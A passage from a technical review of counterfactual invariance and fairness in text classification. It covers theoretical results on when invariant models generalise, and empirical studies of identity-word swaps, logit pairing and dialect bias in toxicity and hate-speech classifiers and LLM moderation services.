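Neither graph covers a common cause that affects the content of the text. Veitch and colleagues call their restrictive causal structures the main limitation of their paper. Suppose a dataset has 100 stories from a forum for complaints about neighbours, where 80% of stories involve bad behaviour and 50% mention a smell. It also has 100 stories from a general forum, where the figures are 40% and 10%. Within each forum, smells and bad behaviour are unrelated. A model that ignores smells and always reaches the correct verdict will answer "wrong" for 44 of the 60 stories that mention a smell (73%) and 76 of the 140 that don't (54%). It violates demographic parity because stories that mention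 a smell come more often from the complaints forum, where bad behaviour is more common. Penalising this difference would push the model away from correct verdicts.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove a more general signature that covers such cases. An invariant model's output must be independent of Z among items that have the same values for a set of other variables that accounts for every non-causal link between Z and the output. Here that set contains only the forum. In the complaints forum, the model answers "wrong" for 80% of stories with a smell and 80% of those without, and in the general forum both rates are 40%.

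This works only if the data record the common cause. Preference datasets rarely record the writer's knowledge, which can affect both the length and the accuracy of a response. Demographic parity with respect to length may therefore penalise a reward model for rewarding accuracy.

### Accuracy when the correlation shifts

An invariant model is most useful when the correlation between Z and the label changes. Suppose Z is whether a comment mentions a religion, and a model that uses only the part of the comment unaffected by Z is 80% accurate both on the training data and on another website. A model that relies on Z is 90% accurate on the training data but only 20% accurate on the other website.

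Veitch and colleagues call two datasets causally compatible if they share a causal graph, have the same proportion of each label, and differ only in the common cause or the selection that links Z to the label. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that performs best on the training data is also the best invariant model for every compatible dataset.

The theorem needs the fewest assumptions when the label causes the text. In every setting, the unaffected part then depends on the label in the same way and the labels occur in the same proportions, so the model's accuracy also stays the same. If the text causes the label and the correlation comes from selection, the theorem also requires that correlation to be purely spurious.

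If the text causes the label and the correlation comes from a common cause, which is probably frequent in annotated data, the theorem also assumes that the common cause adds the same amount to the label whatever the text contains. Suppose people on one website swear mainly at friends and people on another swear mainly at enemies. The same words then mean different things on the two sites, and a model trained on the first will not suit the second, even if it is invariant. The assumption is also hard to satisfy for yes-or-no labels, since a probability already near 1 has little room to rise.

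The requirement that labels occur in the same proportions is also restrictive because toxicity datasets often contain a far larger share of toxic comments than a website does.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tested what happens when labels are biased. They took census data on income, added an artificial group variable that affected some of the other data, and corrupted the labels for one group. On the corrupted data, an ordinary model was right 82.8% of the time and an invariant one 77.0%. On uncorrupted data, the ordinary model was right 80.3% of the time and the invariant one 82.0%. A model can therefore agree less with biased labels but predict the true ones better. However, the advantage was small, and the theory does not guarantee it because the training data contain no true labels.

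### Information that an invariant model discards

An invariant model cannot use the shared part of a text, even where it reliably predicts the label. Veitch and colleagues prove this with an example in which the text is a single bit that equals 1 only if the label and Z both equal 1.

For example, suppose workers write stories to order. Half of the stories are about a broken promise and half are not, and the injured friend narrates half of each kind. The word "betrayed" appears in every story where the friend narrates a broken promise, and in no others. Nothing else in the stories indicates whether a promise was broken. Because the word would disappear if the narrator changed, a model that is invariant to the narrator cannot use it. Such a model has to give every story the same output, so it is right 50% of the time. A model that predicts a broken promise only when the word appears is right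 75% of the time. As long as half the stories are about broken promises, that model is never right less than 50% of the time, whoever narrates them.

The best invariant model is therefore not always the safest choice for an unknown dataset. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is the safest if, besides the earlier theorem's conditions, the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with at least two labels. Any model that predicts better by using the nuisance variable in one dataset will then predict worse in a compatible dataset where the correlation is reversed.

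Features that mix the label with a nuisance can also be harmful. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, consider a numerical label y, a nuisance z and two features that are roughly y − z and y + z. If z averages a·y, the feature y − z averages (1 − a)y. This feature rises with the label when a = 0 and falls when a = 2, so a model trained to rely on it in one of these settings would be badly wrong in the other. A model can safely use the sum of the two features, which is roughly 2y because z cancels.

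Puli and colleagues prove that predictions from a summary of this kind are never worse than predictions from the label frequencies alone, however the correlation between the nuisance and the label shifts, provided the summary meets one condition. In data where the nuisance and the label are unrelated, knowing the nuisance must add nothing about the label once the summary is known. This condition also excludes "betrayed", because when the word is absent, knowing the narrator still helps predict the label.

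Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculate exactly how much invariance increases prediction error when every item has a single counterfactual twin. The best invariant prediction is the average of the best ordinary predictions for the item and its twin, weighted by how common each value of Z is. If annotators blame Tom 70% of the time when Kevin is his friend and 50% when Kevin is his brother, and both versions are equally common, the invariant model predicts 60% for both. Its average squared error increases by the variance of Z times the squared difference between the two rates, or 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, the average loss increases by the information that Z provides about the label once the unaffected factors are known.

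The formula measures how much worse the model predicts the recorded labels, so it gives 0.01 whether or not those labels are biased. If a brother really has a weaker claim to Tom's Saturday than a friend, the model has lost accurate information, but if the annotators were biased, it has only stopped reproducing their bias.

### One dataset, every degree of invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have the independence signature that counterfactual invariance implies without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans use a two-variable example to show how far from invariant such a model can be.

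In this example, let Z be a tweet's dialect, either AAE or other English, and let Y be a classifier's output, 1 if it flags the tweet and 0 if it does not. Assume that no common cause or selection links Z and Y. Each tweet falls into one of four types: the classifier would flag it in both dialects, in neither, only in AAE, or only in other English.

Suppose the classifier leaves a share p of the tweets unflagged in both dialects, so that demographic parity holds exactly. Let λ be the share of tweets that it would never flag. The other shares follow from p and λ. It would always flag 1 − 2p + λ, flag p − λ only in AAE, and flag p − λ only in other English. The share of tweets that get the same output in both dialects is the sum of those it would never flag and those it would always flag:

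P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = 1 − 2p + 2λ.

When p = 0.5 this equals 2λ, and λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

| λ | Never flagged | Always flagged | Flagged only in AAE | Flagged only in other English | Same output in both dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In every row, the classifier flags half of the tweets in each dialect, so the observed data are the same. Yet changing the dialect would reverse every decision in the top row and none in the bottom row. Collecting more tweets would confirm the two 50% rates but would not reduce the uncertainty about λ.

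This is unknown, even though a developer can run the classifier on any tweet, because the tweets aren't paired. The data contain a set of AAE tweets and a set of tweets in other English, but don't record which tweet in the second set is the counterpart of a given tweet in the first.

Fawkes and Evans extend the example to larger models and prove that no set of independences limits how often the output would change. The flagging rates can sometimes limit it. If the classifier flags only 10% of each group, then p = 0.9 and λ must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so at least 80% of tweets get the same output in both dialects. Even then, every flagged tweet might have been flagged only because of its dialect.

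Data can also prove that a model is not invariant. If the classifier flags 50% of AAE tweets and 30% of the others, and only dialect can explain the gap, changing the dialect would change the output for at least 20% of tweets. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) makes the same point about university admissions, where a valid test of demographic parity also tests counterfactual fairness if sex and admission have no hidden common cause. However, a model can pass such a test without being invariant.

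### Why only unaffected variables are safe

In the example with p = 0.5, the classifier is fully invariant only if λ is exactly 0.5. If λ were picked at random from its continuous range, the probability of getting that value would be zero. Fawkes and Evans prove the same for all causal models with discrete variables. Among the models that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible models.

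Kusner and colleagues showed that a prediction is counterfactually invariant to Z if it uses only variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all discrete models, these are the only invariant predictions.

Suppose a model uses a variable D that Z affects. Using D means that at least two of its values, say d and d′, lead to different outputs when the other inputs stay the same. If there is any chance, however small, that changing Z turns d into d′ and leaves the other inputs unchanged, the model is not invariant.

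Fawkes and Evans give examples of exceptions. In one, Z either adds 2 to a number or leaves it alone, and the output depends only on whether the number is even. Adding 2 never changes whether a number is even, so the output is invariant although Z affects its input. But if Z added 1 instead of 2 in one case in a million, the output would no longer be invariant.

If Z affects every variable that the model can use, the only invariant model is one with a constant output, such as "not toxic" for every tweet. That would be a serious problem for text, since dialect can affect almost every word of a tweet.

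The result is less damaging in practice, for two reasons. First, it concerns only exact invariance. A classifier with λ = 0.49 in the example would treat 98% of tweets alike, which may be good enough. Second, real influences aren't picked at random from all conceivable ones. Translating a tweet about cooking into another dialect does not turn it into a tweet about football, so a model can safely use the topic. But we have to know beforehand what dialect can change, because we can't learn it from the flagging rates.

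### Counterfactual fairness and the assumptions behind it

When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced four years earlier. Given a person with observed features x and attribute a, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other possible value a′. The notation A←a′ means that someone sets the attribute to a′ in the causal model. The calculation has three steps. The analyst infers the person's hidden background factors from what is observed, changes the attribute, and works out what the person's other features and the prediction would then have been. Fawkes and Evans prove that this definition is equivalent to that of Veitch and colleagues.

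Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, so their definition does not say how to decide what belongs on it. It can also be unclear what else should change when an attribute changes. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court assesses for his risk of reoffending, and ask which White Bob to compare him with. White Bob might have White parents and have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood, or he might have grown up in a different one. Similarly, a writer who changes Tom's name to Emeka has to decide whether to change the job, the city and the friends too.

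Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that researchers could avoid these difficulties. They claimed that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second claim with an example similar to the one about dialects. In each of two groups, people's scores follow a bell curve. A model outputs how many standard deviations a person's score is above their own group's average. The outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. The model is counterfactually fair only if a person who is one standard deviation above average in their own group would also have been one above average in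 the other. That depends on the correlation ρ between the score a person has and the score they would have had in the other group. The model is fair if ρ = 1, but if ρ = 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average would on average have been only half a standard deviation above it in the other group. Nobody ever has both scores, so no data can determine ρ, not even data from an experiment that assigned people to groups at random.

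Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. One is that a single hidden factor determines both of a person's scores, which makes ρ equal to 1.

Anthis and Veitch show that, under stated assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different group fairness measure in each of three situations. It is equivalent to demographic parity when the recorded labels are biased, to equalized odds when the data were selected by label and group, and to calibration when the selection depended on the group and the features that the model uses. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of labels in each group. In their experiment with census data, the fair model satisfied the matching measure to within 0.004 in all three situations.

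These equivalences require a purely spurious association and faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. The top row of the table above violates faithfulness because dialect affects every tweet, but the effects in the two directions balance perfectly. Faithfulness is often reasonable for natural processes, because such a balance would be a coincidence. It is much less reasonable for a model trained to equalise the two rates, since cancelling effects are one way to do that. Silva likewise compares building a predictor to satisfy demographic parity with creating an unfaithful distribution.

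Researchers have recently looked for assumptions that would make counterfactual fairness measurable. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement that everything else stay fixed. They consider students whose coursework depends on their sex, their ability and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. In the counterfactual world, a student's ability stays the same but the chance events are drawn again. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability. This can be checked only if each student's ability can be calculated from the observed data, and the paper assumes that the formula is known.

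The weaker definition, which constrains only distributions, also allows cases that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) rules out. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which a fair coin decides whether the output copies Z or reverses it. The output has the same distribution for both values of Z, but changing Z without changing the coin's result would always change the output.

Other work keeps the original question and restricts the possible causal models. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes two models that produce identical data but disagree about counterfactuals. If the observed cause is 1 and the outcome is y, one model implies that the outcome would have been −y had the cause been −1, while the other implies it would still have been y. The paper proves that the answer becomes unique if the relation between hidden factors and observed values cannot be relabelled differently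 in different contexts. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) uses additional data instead. Within the class of models it considers, ordinary observations and data from two further environments are enough to determine every counterfactual.

With text, someone can try to write the missing version directly, though it may not be exactly the text that would have existed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and uses rewrites by language models as approximations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues calculate how much such errors matter. If every approximate twin is within a distance ε of the true one, and the best ordinary model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then averaging its predictions over the item and the approximate twin leaves an average violation of at most L × ε. Nobody can calculate this bound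 for text, because measuring ε would require the true twin.

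## Training toxicity classifiers on comments with identity words swapped

The counterfactual version of a short comment is sometimes easy to write. Changing one word turns "Some people are gay" into "Some people are straight." Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained toxicity classifiers on swaps of this kind. An ordinary classifier had given the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.98 and the second 0.02, because "gay" appeared relatively often in the toxic comments in its training data.

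### The swap function

Garg and colleagues used a list of 50 identity terms from earlier work by Dixon and colleagues. Three of them are two-word phrases and the rest are single words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Christian". For any two terms a and a′, the swap function replaces every a in a comment with a′ and every a′ with a. A comment that contains neither term has no swapped version for that pair. If Φ(x) is the set of all swapped versions of a comment x, a classifier f meets the requirement when

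|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the largest difference that the developer will tolerate. With ε = 0, this is counterfactual invariance for these particular swaps.

The swap changes a word in the comment, not the writer's identity, so checking the requirement doesn't involve imagining what someone's life would have been like in another ethnic group. This makes the requirement easy to check but narrow. For example, the swap function turns "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church", although the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple".

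Garg and colleagues trained the classifiers on Wikipedia comments from a public collection of 160,000 that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They tested them on comments from another internet forum where identity terms are more common, and calculated the average difference in score between a comment and its swapped versions, which they call the gap. They used only comments of up to ten words, since a swap in a longer comment is more likely to produce nonsense. Thirty-five of the single words were available during training, and the researchers held back the other twelve to test whether the effect carried over to new words.

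### Hiding, copying and pairing

One method replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder before the comment reaches the classifier. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become identical inputs, so they always receive the same score. The scores can still depend on other words that tend to appear in comments about a particular group.

Another method adds swapped copies to the training data and gives each copy the label of its original. Suppose 60 of 100 comments with "gay" are toxic and 10 of 100 comments with "straight" are toxic. If every comment gets a copy with the other word, each word appears in 200 comments, 70 of them toxic, so which word a comment contains no longer predicts its label.

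The third method, logit pairing, changes the loss. A logit g(x) is the classifier's output before the function σ turns it into a probability, so that f(x) = σ(g(x)). Training then minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here J is the ordinary loss for a comment x with label y, E is the average over the comment's swapped versions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To save computing time, the program picks one swapped version at random instead of averaging over all. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, which differ by 7.8. If "Some people are gay" is labeled "non-toxic", a score of 0.98 gives an ordinary loss of 3.9. The penalty adds 7.8 when λ = 1, but only 0.4 when λ = 0.05.

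| Training method | Gap, listed words | Gap, unlisted words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Hiding the terms | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Adding swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

These gaps are for non-toxic comments. Adding swapped copies to the training data barely reduced them, and it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226 on a separate set of artificial non-toxic sentences. This is probably because the ordinary loss compares the prediction for each version with its label but never compares the two predictions with each other.

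Logit pairing does compare them, and with λ = 5 it removed about 99% of the gap for listed words but only 16% for unlisted words. The classifier represents each word as a vector, and Garg and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different identity words (1 means they point in the same direction). It was 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.87 after logit pairing. So the classifier had apparently learned that 35 particular words are nearly interchangeable, rather than the general rule that a comment's toxicity doesn't depend on the group it mentions.

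An incomplete list can even widen a gap. The list omitted "Christian". The ordinary classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" at 0.04. With the listed words hidden, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference grew from 0.24 to 0.45.

None of the methods reduced overall accuracy, which Garg and colleagues measured as the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one. This stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. But the test used Wikipedia comments, where identity terms are rarer, so a change in how the classifier treats those terms would hardly affect the result. Among comments that did contain a listed word, the classifiers with smaller gaps correctly classified more of the harmless comments but fewer of the toxic ones.

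### Equal scores that are equally wrong

An invariant classifier can still be wrong about both comments in a pair. The table lists the scores for "Some people are ..." completed with each of five words.

| Training method | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Hiding the terms | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
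| Adding swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All five sentences are harmless. A website that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would remove one of them if it used the ordinary classifier and four if it used the classifier with hidden terms. The second classifier is perfectly invariant for the listed words but makes more mistakes, because it treats every word on the list as a sign of toxicity, as the ordinary classifier did with "gay".

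On its own, the placeholder scores 0.54, whereas a listed word averages 0.12 after logit pairing. The penalty doesn't explain this difference, because it is zero whenever the two scores it compares are equal, whether both are high or both are low. The labels and the details of training must therefore determine the shared score. A developer who uses logit pairing on other data can't assume that this score will be low, and has to check harmless sentences separately.

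### Asymmetric counterfactuals

"That's so gay" uses an identity word as an insult, but "That's so straight" usually doesn't. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the two comments deserve different labels even though only the identity word has changed. A classifier that must give both the same score will either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark.

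To see how much this matters, the researchers looked at the toxic comments with identity terms on which the classifier trained with logit pairing at λ = 5 and the ordinary classifier disagreed. The classifier with logit pairing missed 83 comments that the ordinary one caught, and one researcher judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 comments that the ordinary one missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

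Asymmetry thus accounts for about a third of the new misses. The ordinary classifier may have caught the other 56 comments only because they contained an identity word. If the rest of a nasty comment earns it a score of 0.4 and the word "gay" raises this to 0.6, a classifier that ignores the word will miss the comment, even though it would be no less nasty with a different identity word. Removing every asymmetric pair from the training data would not prevent such misses. They also help explain why, at λ = 1, the average difference between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.104, while the difference in the share of harmless comments recognised fell from 0.084 to 0.039.

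Garg and colleagues tried to avoid asymmetric pairs by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions, while an attack on one group may make no sense as an attack on another. But "black power" can be harmless where "white power" is not.

The restriction was supposed to leave the classifier free to distinguish the groups on toxic comments, but the gap there still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 at λ = 1, close to the 0.010 that the unrestricted penalty produced. This is again because of how the classifier represents words. Training on "Some people are gay" makes "gay" and "straight" nearly interchangeable, including in "That's so gay." Newer models compute a word's representation from its context, so they could in principle treat the two words alike in one sentence and differently in another. But someone would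 still have to specify in which sentences the words should be treated alike, and that requires judging what ought to count as toxic.

### Choosing swaps by their likelihood

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model to identify which identity swaps keep a hateful post hateful. In its example, a post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hateful if "Mexicans" is changed to "Hispanics", but not if it is changed to "women". The version about women is also a strange thing to write, which a language model can detect.

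They used GPT-2, which estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. The log-likelihood of a whole post is the sum

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁).

For each post x, they generated versions with the group term swapped for others from a list of 77, and kept a version x′ only if it was at least as likely as the original, P(x′) ≥ P(x). They then applied logit pairing as before, but only to the versions they kept. A post built on a stereotype should become less likely when the group changes, so few of its swapped versions should pass the filter.

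They tested the rule on two collections, 27,557 posts from the far-right network Gab and 10,944 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table gives an F1 score and a gap for each classifier. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier finds with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. The gap is measured on template sentences in which the group should make no difference. A higher F1 and a lower gap are better.

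| Training method | Gab: F1 | Gab: gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| Pairing, all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| Pairing, random words as substitutes | 66.5 | 1.24 | 80.6 | 0.99 |
| Pairing, swaps chosen by likelihood | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

The likelihood rule gave the smallest gaps without lowering F1, and it clearly beat the earlier approach of pairing every swap of a non-hateful post. But part of the improvement on Stormfront may not come from choosing sensible swaps, because replacing group terms with random words also raised F1 there.

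Likelihood is a more doubtful guide to which swaps preserve a post's moral character. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked annotators, who also co-wrote the study, which of two swaps better preserved the hatefulness and likelihood of a post. Their choices matched the language model's 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators agreed with one another much more, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the question seems to have had a reasonably clear answer that the model often missed.

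The rule can also treat the same pair of sentences differently depending on which one is in the training data, although that has no bearing on whether they deserve the same label. One sentence in any pair is at least as likely as the other, so every pair passes the test in at least one direction. Suppose GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "That's so gay" than to "That's so straight". If the training data contain the insult, the rule rejects the swap and the classifier can still learn to label the insult as toxic. If they contain "That's so straight", the rule accepts the swap and penalises the classifier for scoring the two differently.

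Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues see an advantage in the rule pairing posts with more stereotypical versions, because frequent targets of hate speech would otherwise get less protection from false alarms. This aim is reasonable for harmless posts, but it means that the rule does not exclude asymmetric pairs. Nearly every post also had at least one acceptable swap, since the original wording was the most likely version in only 2.9% of the Gab posts they examined.

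Likelihood also depends on how common a word is. "My neighbour is Taoist" is probably less likely than "My neighbour is Christian" simply because people write about Taoists less often. The rule would therefore discard a swap from "Christian" to "Taoist" here, though nobody could object to it. The rule seems best understood as a way to remove unnatural sentences from the training data, which can improve a classifier but does little to settle which groups deserve the same treatment in which contexts.

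Another approach is to build pairs whose labels are meant to differ. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a model that screens requests to AI systems. For each kind of harmful request, its training data include a harmless counterpart with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different intent, so that a term such as "chlorine gas" isn't enough to determine the label. Each text in a pair has its own label, which avoids copying a label to a text it doesn't fit. These pairs teach the model what should affect the label, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore everything else.

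### Dialect

African American English differs from other varieties of English in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary, so creating counterfactual pairs for it requires translation rather than swapping words from a list. Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of training a toxicity classifier on tweets without using such pairs, and then tested correcting the labels with machine translations.

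One method that doesn't use pairs trains a small model to predict a tweet's label from its estimated dialect alone. The main classifier trains together with this small model, which encourages the classifier to rely on information that dialect cannot predict. The developer then discards the small model. Another method trains the classifier only on the third of tweets whose labels are hardest for it to learn, to try to exclude tweets with an easy shortcut.

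| Training method | Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Together with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The first column uses the annotators' labels. The other two use 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that African American and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. Training together with a dialect-only model made almost no difference. Training on the hardest third reduced the false alarms on AAE tweets but only narrowed the difference between the two groups of authors from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points.

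Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier together with a small model that saw only the swear words in a tweet. The classifier flagged 44% of non-toxic tweets with swear words, down from 65%. However, overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false alarms on tweets with neutral identity terms such as "gay" rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, perhaps because a classifier that can't use one shortcut relies more on another.

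Correcting the labels worked best. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 four examples of translation from African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English and used it to translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier labelled its translation non-toxic, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. The method replaces the annotators' labels instead of copying them, so it can correct the annotators' errors as well as the model's.

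This relabeling method depends on the translation changing only the dialect. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this" into "Retweet if you like this", which is accurate. But a translation that omits an insult would make a toxic tweet look harmless. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong. The classifier that judged the translations was also trained on annotators' labels, and the method only changes labels from toxic to non-toxic. The researchers present it as a demonstration and warn against real use, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English (AAE).

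They assume that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label, but point out that this would not hold for identity words, since swapping those changes what a sentence is about. Dialect is therefore a more plausible nuisance variable than the group a comment mentions, but it is much harder to edit. Machine translation may also understate dialect's effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that tests using artificial AAE, as most do, underestimate how much the real dialect affects language models.

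The problem persists in software downloadable today. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the popular classifier toxic-bert scored AAE text 1.8 times higher on average than standard American English for toxicity, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate".

### Moderation by language models

Swapped sentences have since become a common tool for testing moderation systems, and are sometimes used to train them. In 2023, Markov and colleagues used 69,000 artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" to measure and reduce identity bias, according to *HateModerate* (2023).

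Commercial services still had the original problem in 2024. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent sentences with swapped identity words to five of them, including services from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A sentence with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentence with the majority term. For the broader label "LGBTQ+" the difference was 0.05. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. The differences were mostly smaller on hateful sentences, which Hartmann and colleagues attribute to the upper limit on the score. When the rest of a sentence already brings the score close to 1, the identity word can't add much, so a small difference on toxic text is weak evidence that a system ignores identity.

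Many systems now use a general-purpose language model to reach a verdict, and sentences with the same score can get different verdicts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, made by combining the names of 125 groups with fixed phrases. Several language models gave each sentence both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed to "hateful" depended on the group. The dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral each used one threshold for all groups (about 0.40 and 0.63, respectively), so any unequal treatment by these services came from the scores.

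Invariance across all 125 groups would be undesirable, because the list includes groups such as members of the Ku Klux Klan. A model that scored praise for the Klan the same as praise for nurses would pass a swap test, but many moderators would consider that a failure. Mistral's moderation service gave positive sentences about Klan members scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that dialect had a larger effect than a stated identity on most of the language models they tested. They took 3,000 sentences and either added a phrase such as "The Indian person said" or had Llama-3-8B rewrite the sentence in one of five dialects. GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict on about 2% of sentences when the phrase was added and on 8% to 11% when the sentence was rewritten in a dialect.

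Some of those changes were probably correct, because the rewrites sometimes altered the threat as well as the dialect. In one example, a sentence about wanting to shoot children became, in its "British" version, a wish for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". British rewrites also changed GPT-4-turbo's verdict more often than African American English (AAE) ones, at 10.5% compared with 8.5%. Prejudice against AAE alone would not produce that result. Rewriting the sentences without changing the dialect would show how many verdicts change for other reasons.

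Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoid rewriting by using HateCheck, a collection of test sentences that includes 421 templates worded identically for seven groups. For each template, they take a model's error on the version about one group and subtract its average error on the other six. The group's excess is the average of these differences over all templates. For example, a template's difference for women is 1 if the model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, and 0.5 if it also misses three of the other versions.

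This comparison can show that an apparent bias comes from the test data. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of those 13 mistakes about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which the collection includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the model's error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people.

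Wang and Song tested four models in September 2026. All had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but the reductions could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and with it Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

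HateCheck gives all seven versions of a template the same label, which is questionable in some cases. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, but "that trans person" draws attention to the characteristic. So a threat to murder "that woman" may express no hostility to women in general, and a model could reasonably label it violent but not hate speech. The pair would then be an asymmetric counterfactual, and part of the measured gap would come from different definitions of hate speech. This argument does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

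## Penalising statistical dependence on the nuisance variable

A writer can try to create a counterfactual pair by swapping an identity word or translating a dialect, but it is harder to create one by changing the length of an answer. An editor cutting a 100-word answer about the causes of a war to 50 words could drop one of the causes, all of the examples or half of every explanation, and each choice would change the quality differently. Logit pairing compares a model's outputs on the two versions, so it needs a believable pair.

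A developer can also penalise a model for departing from one of the two independence signatures, demographic parity or equalized odds. Checking either signature requires only ordinary single texts, so the developer can measure the departure and add it to the loss. A model can satisfy the signature without being invariant, but the penalty still excludes many models that rely on the nuisance variable.

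### Maximum mean discrepancy

Veitch and colleagues measure the departure with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take two sets of scores, P and Q, and a large collection of smooth functions of limited size. The MMD is the biggest gap that any of these functions can produce between its average over P and its average over Q. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the answer follows from a kernel k(a, b), a similarity that is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for distant ones:

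MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

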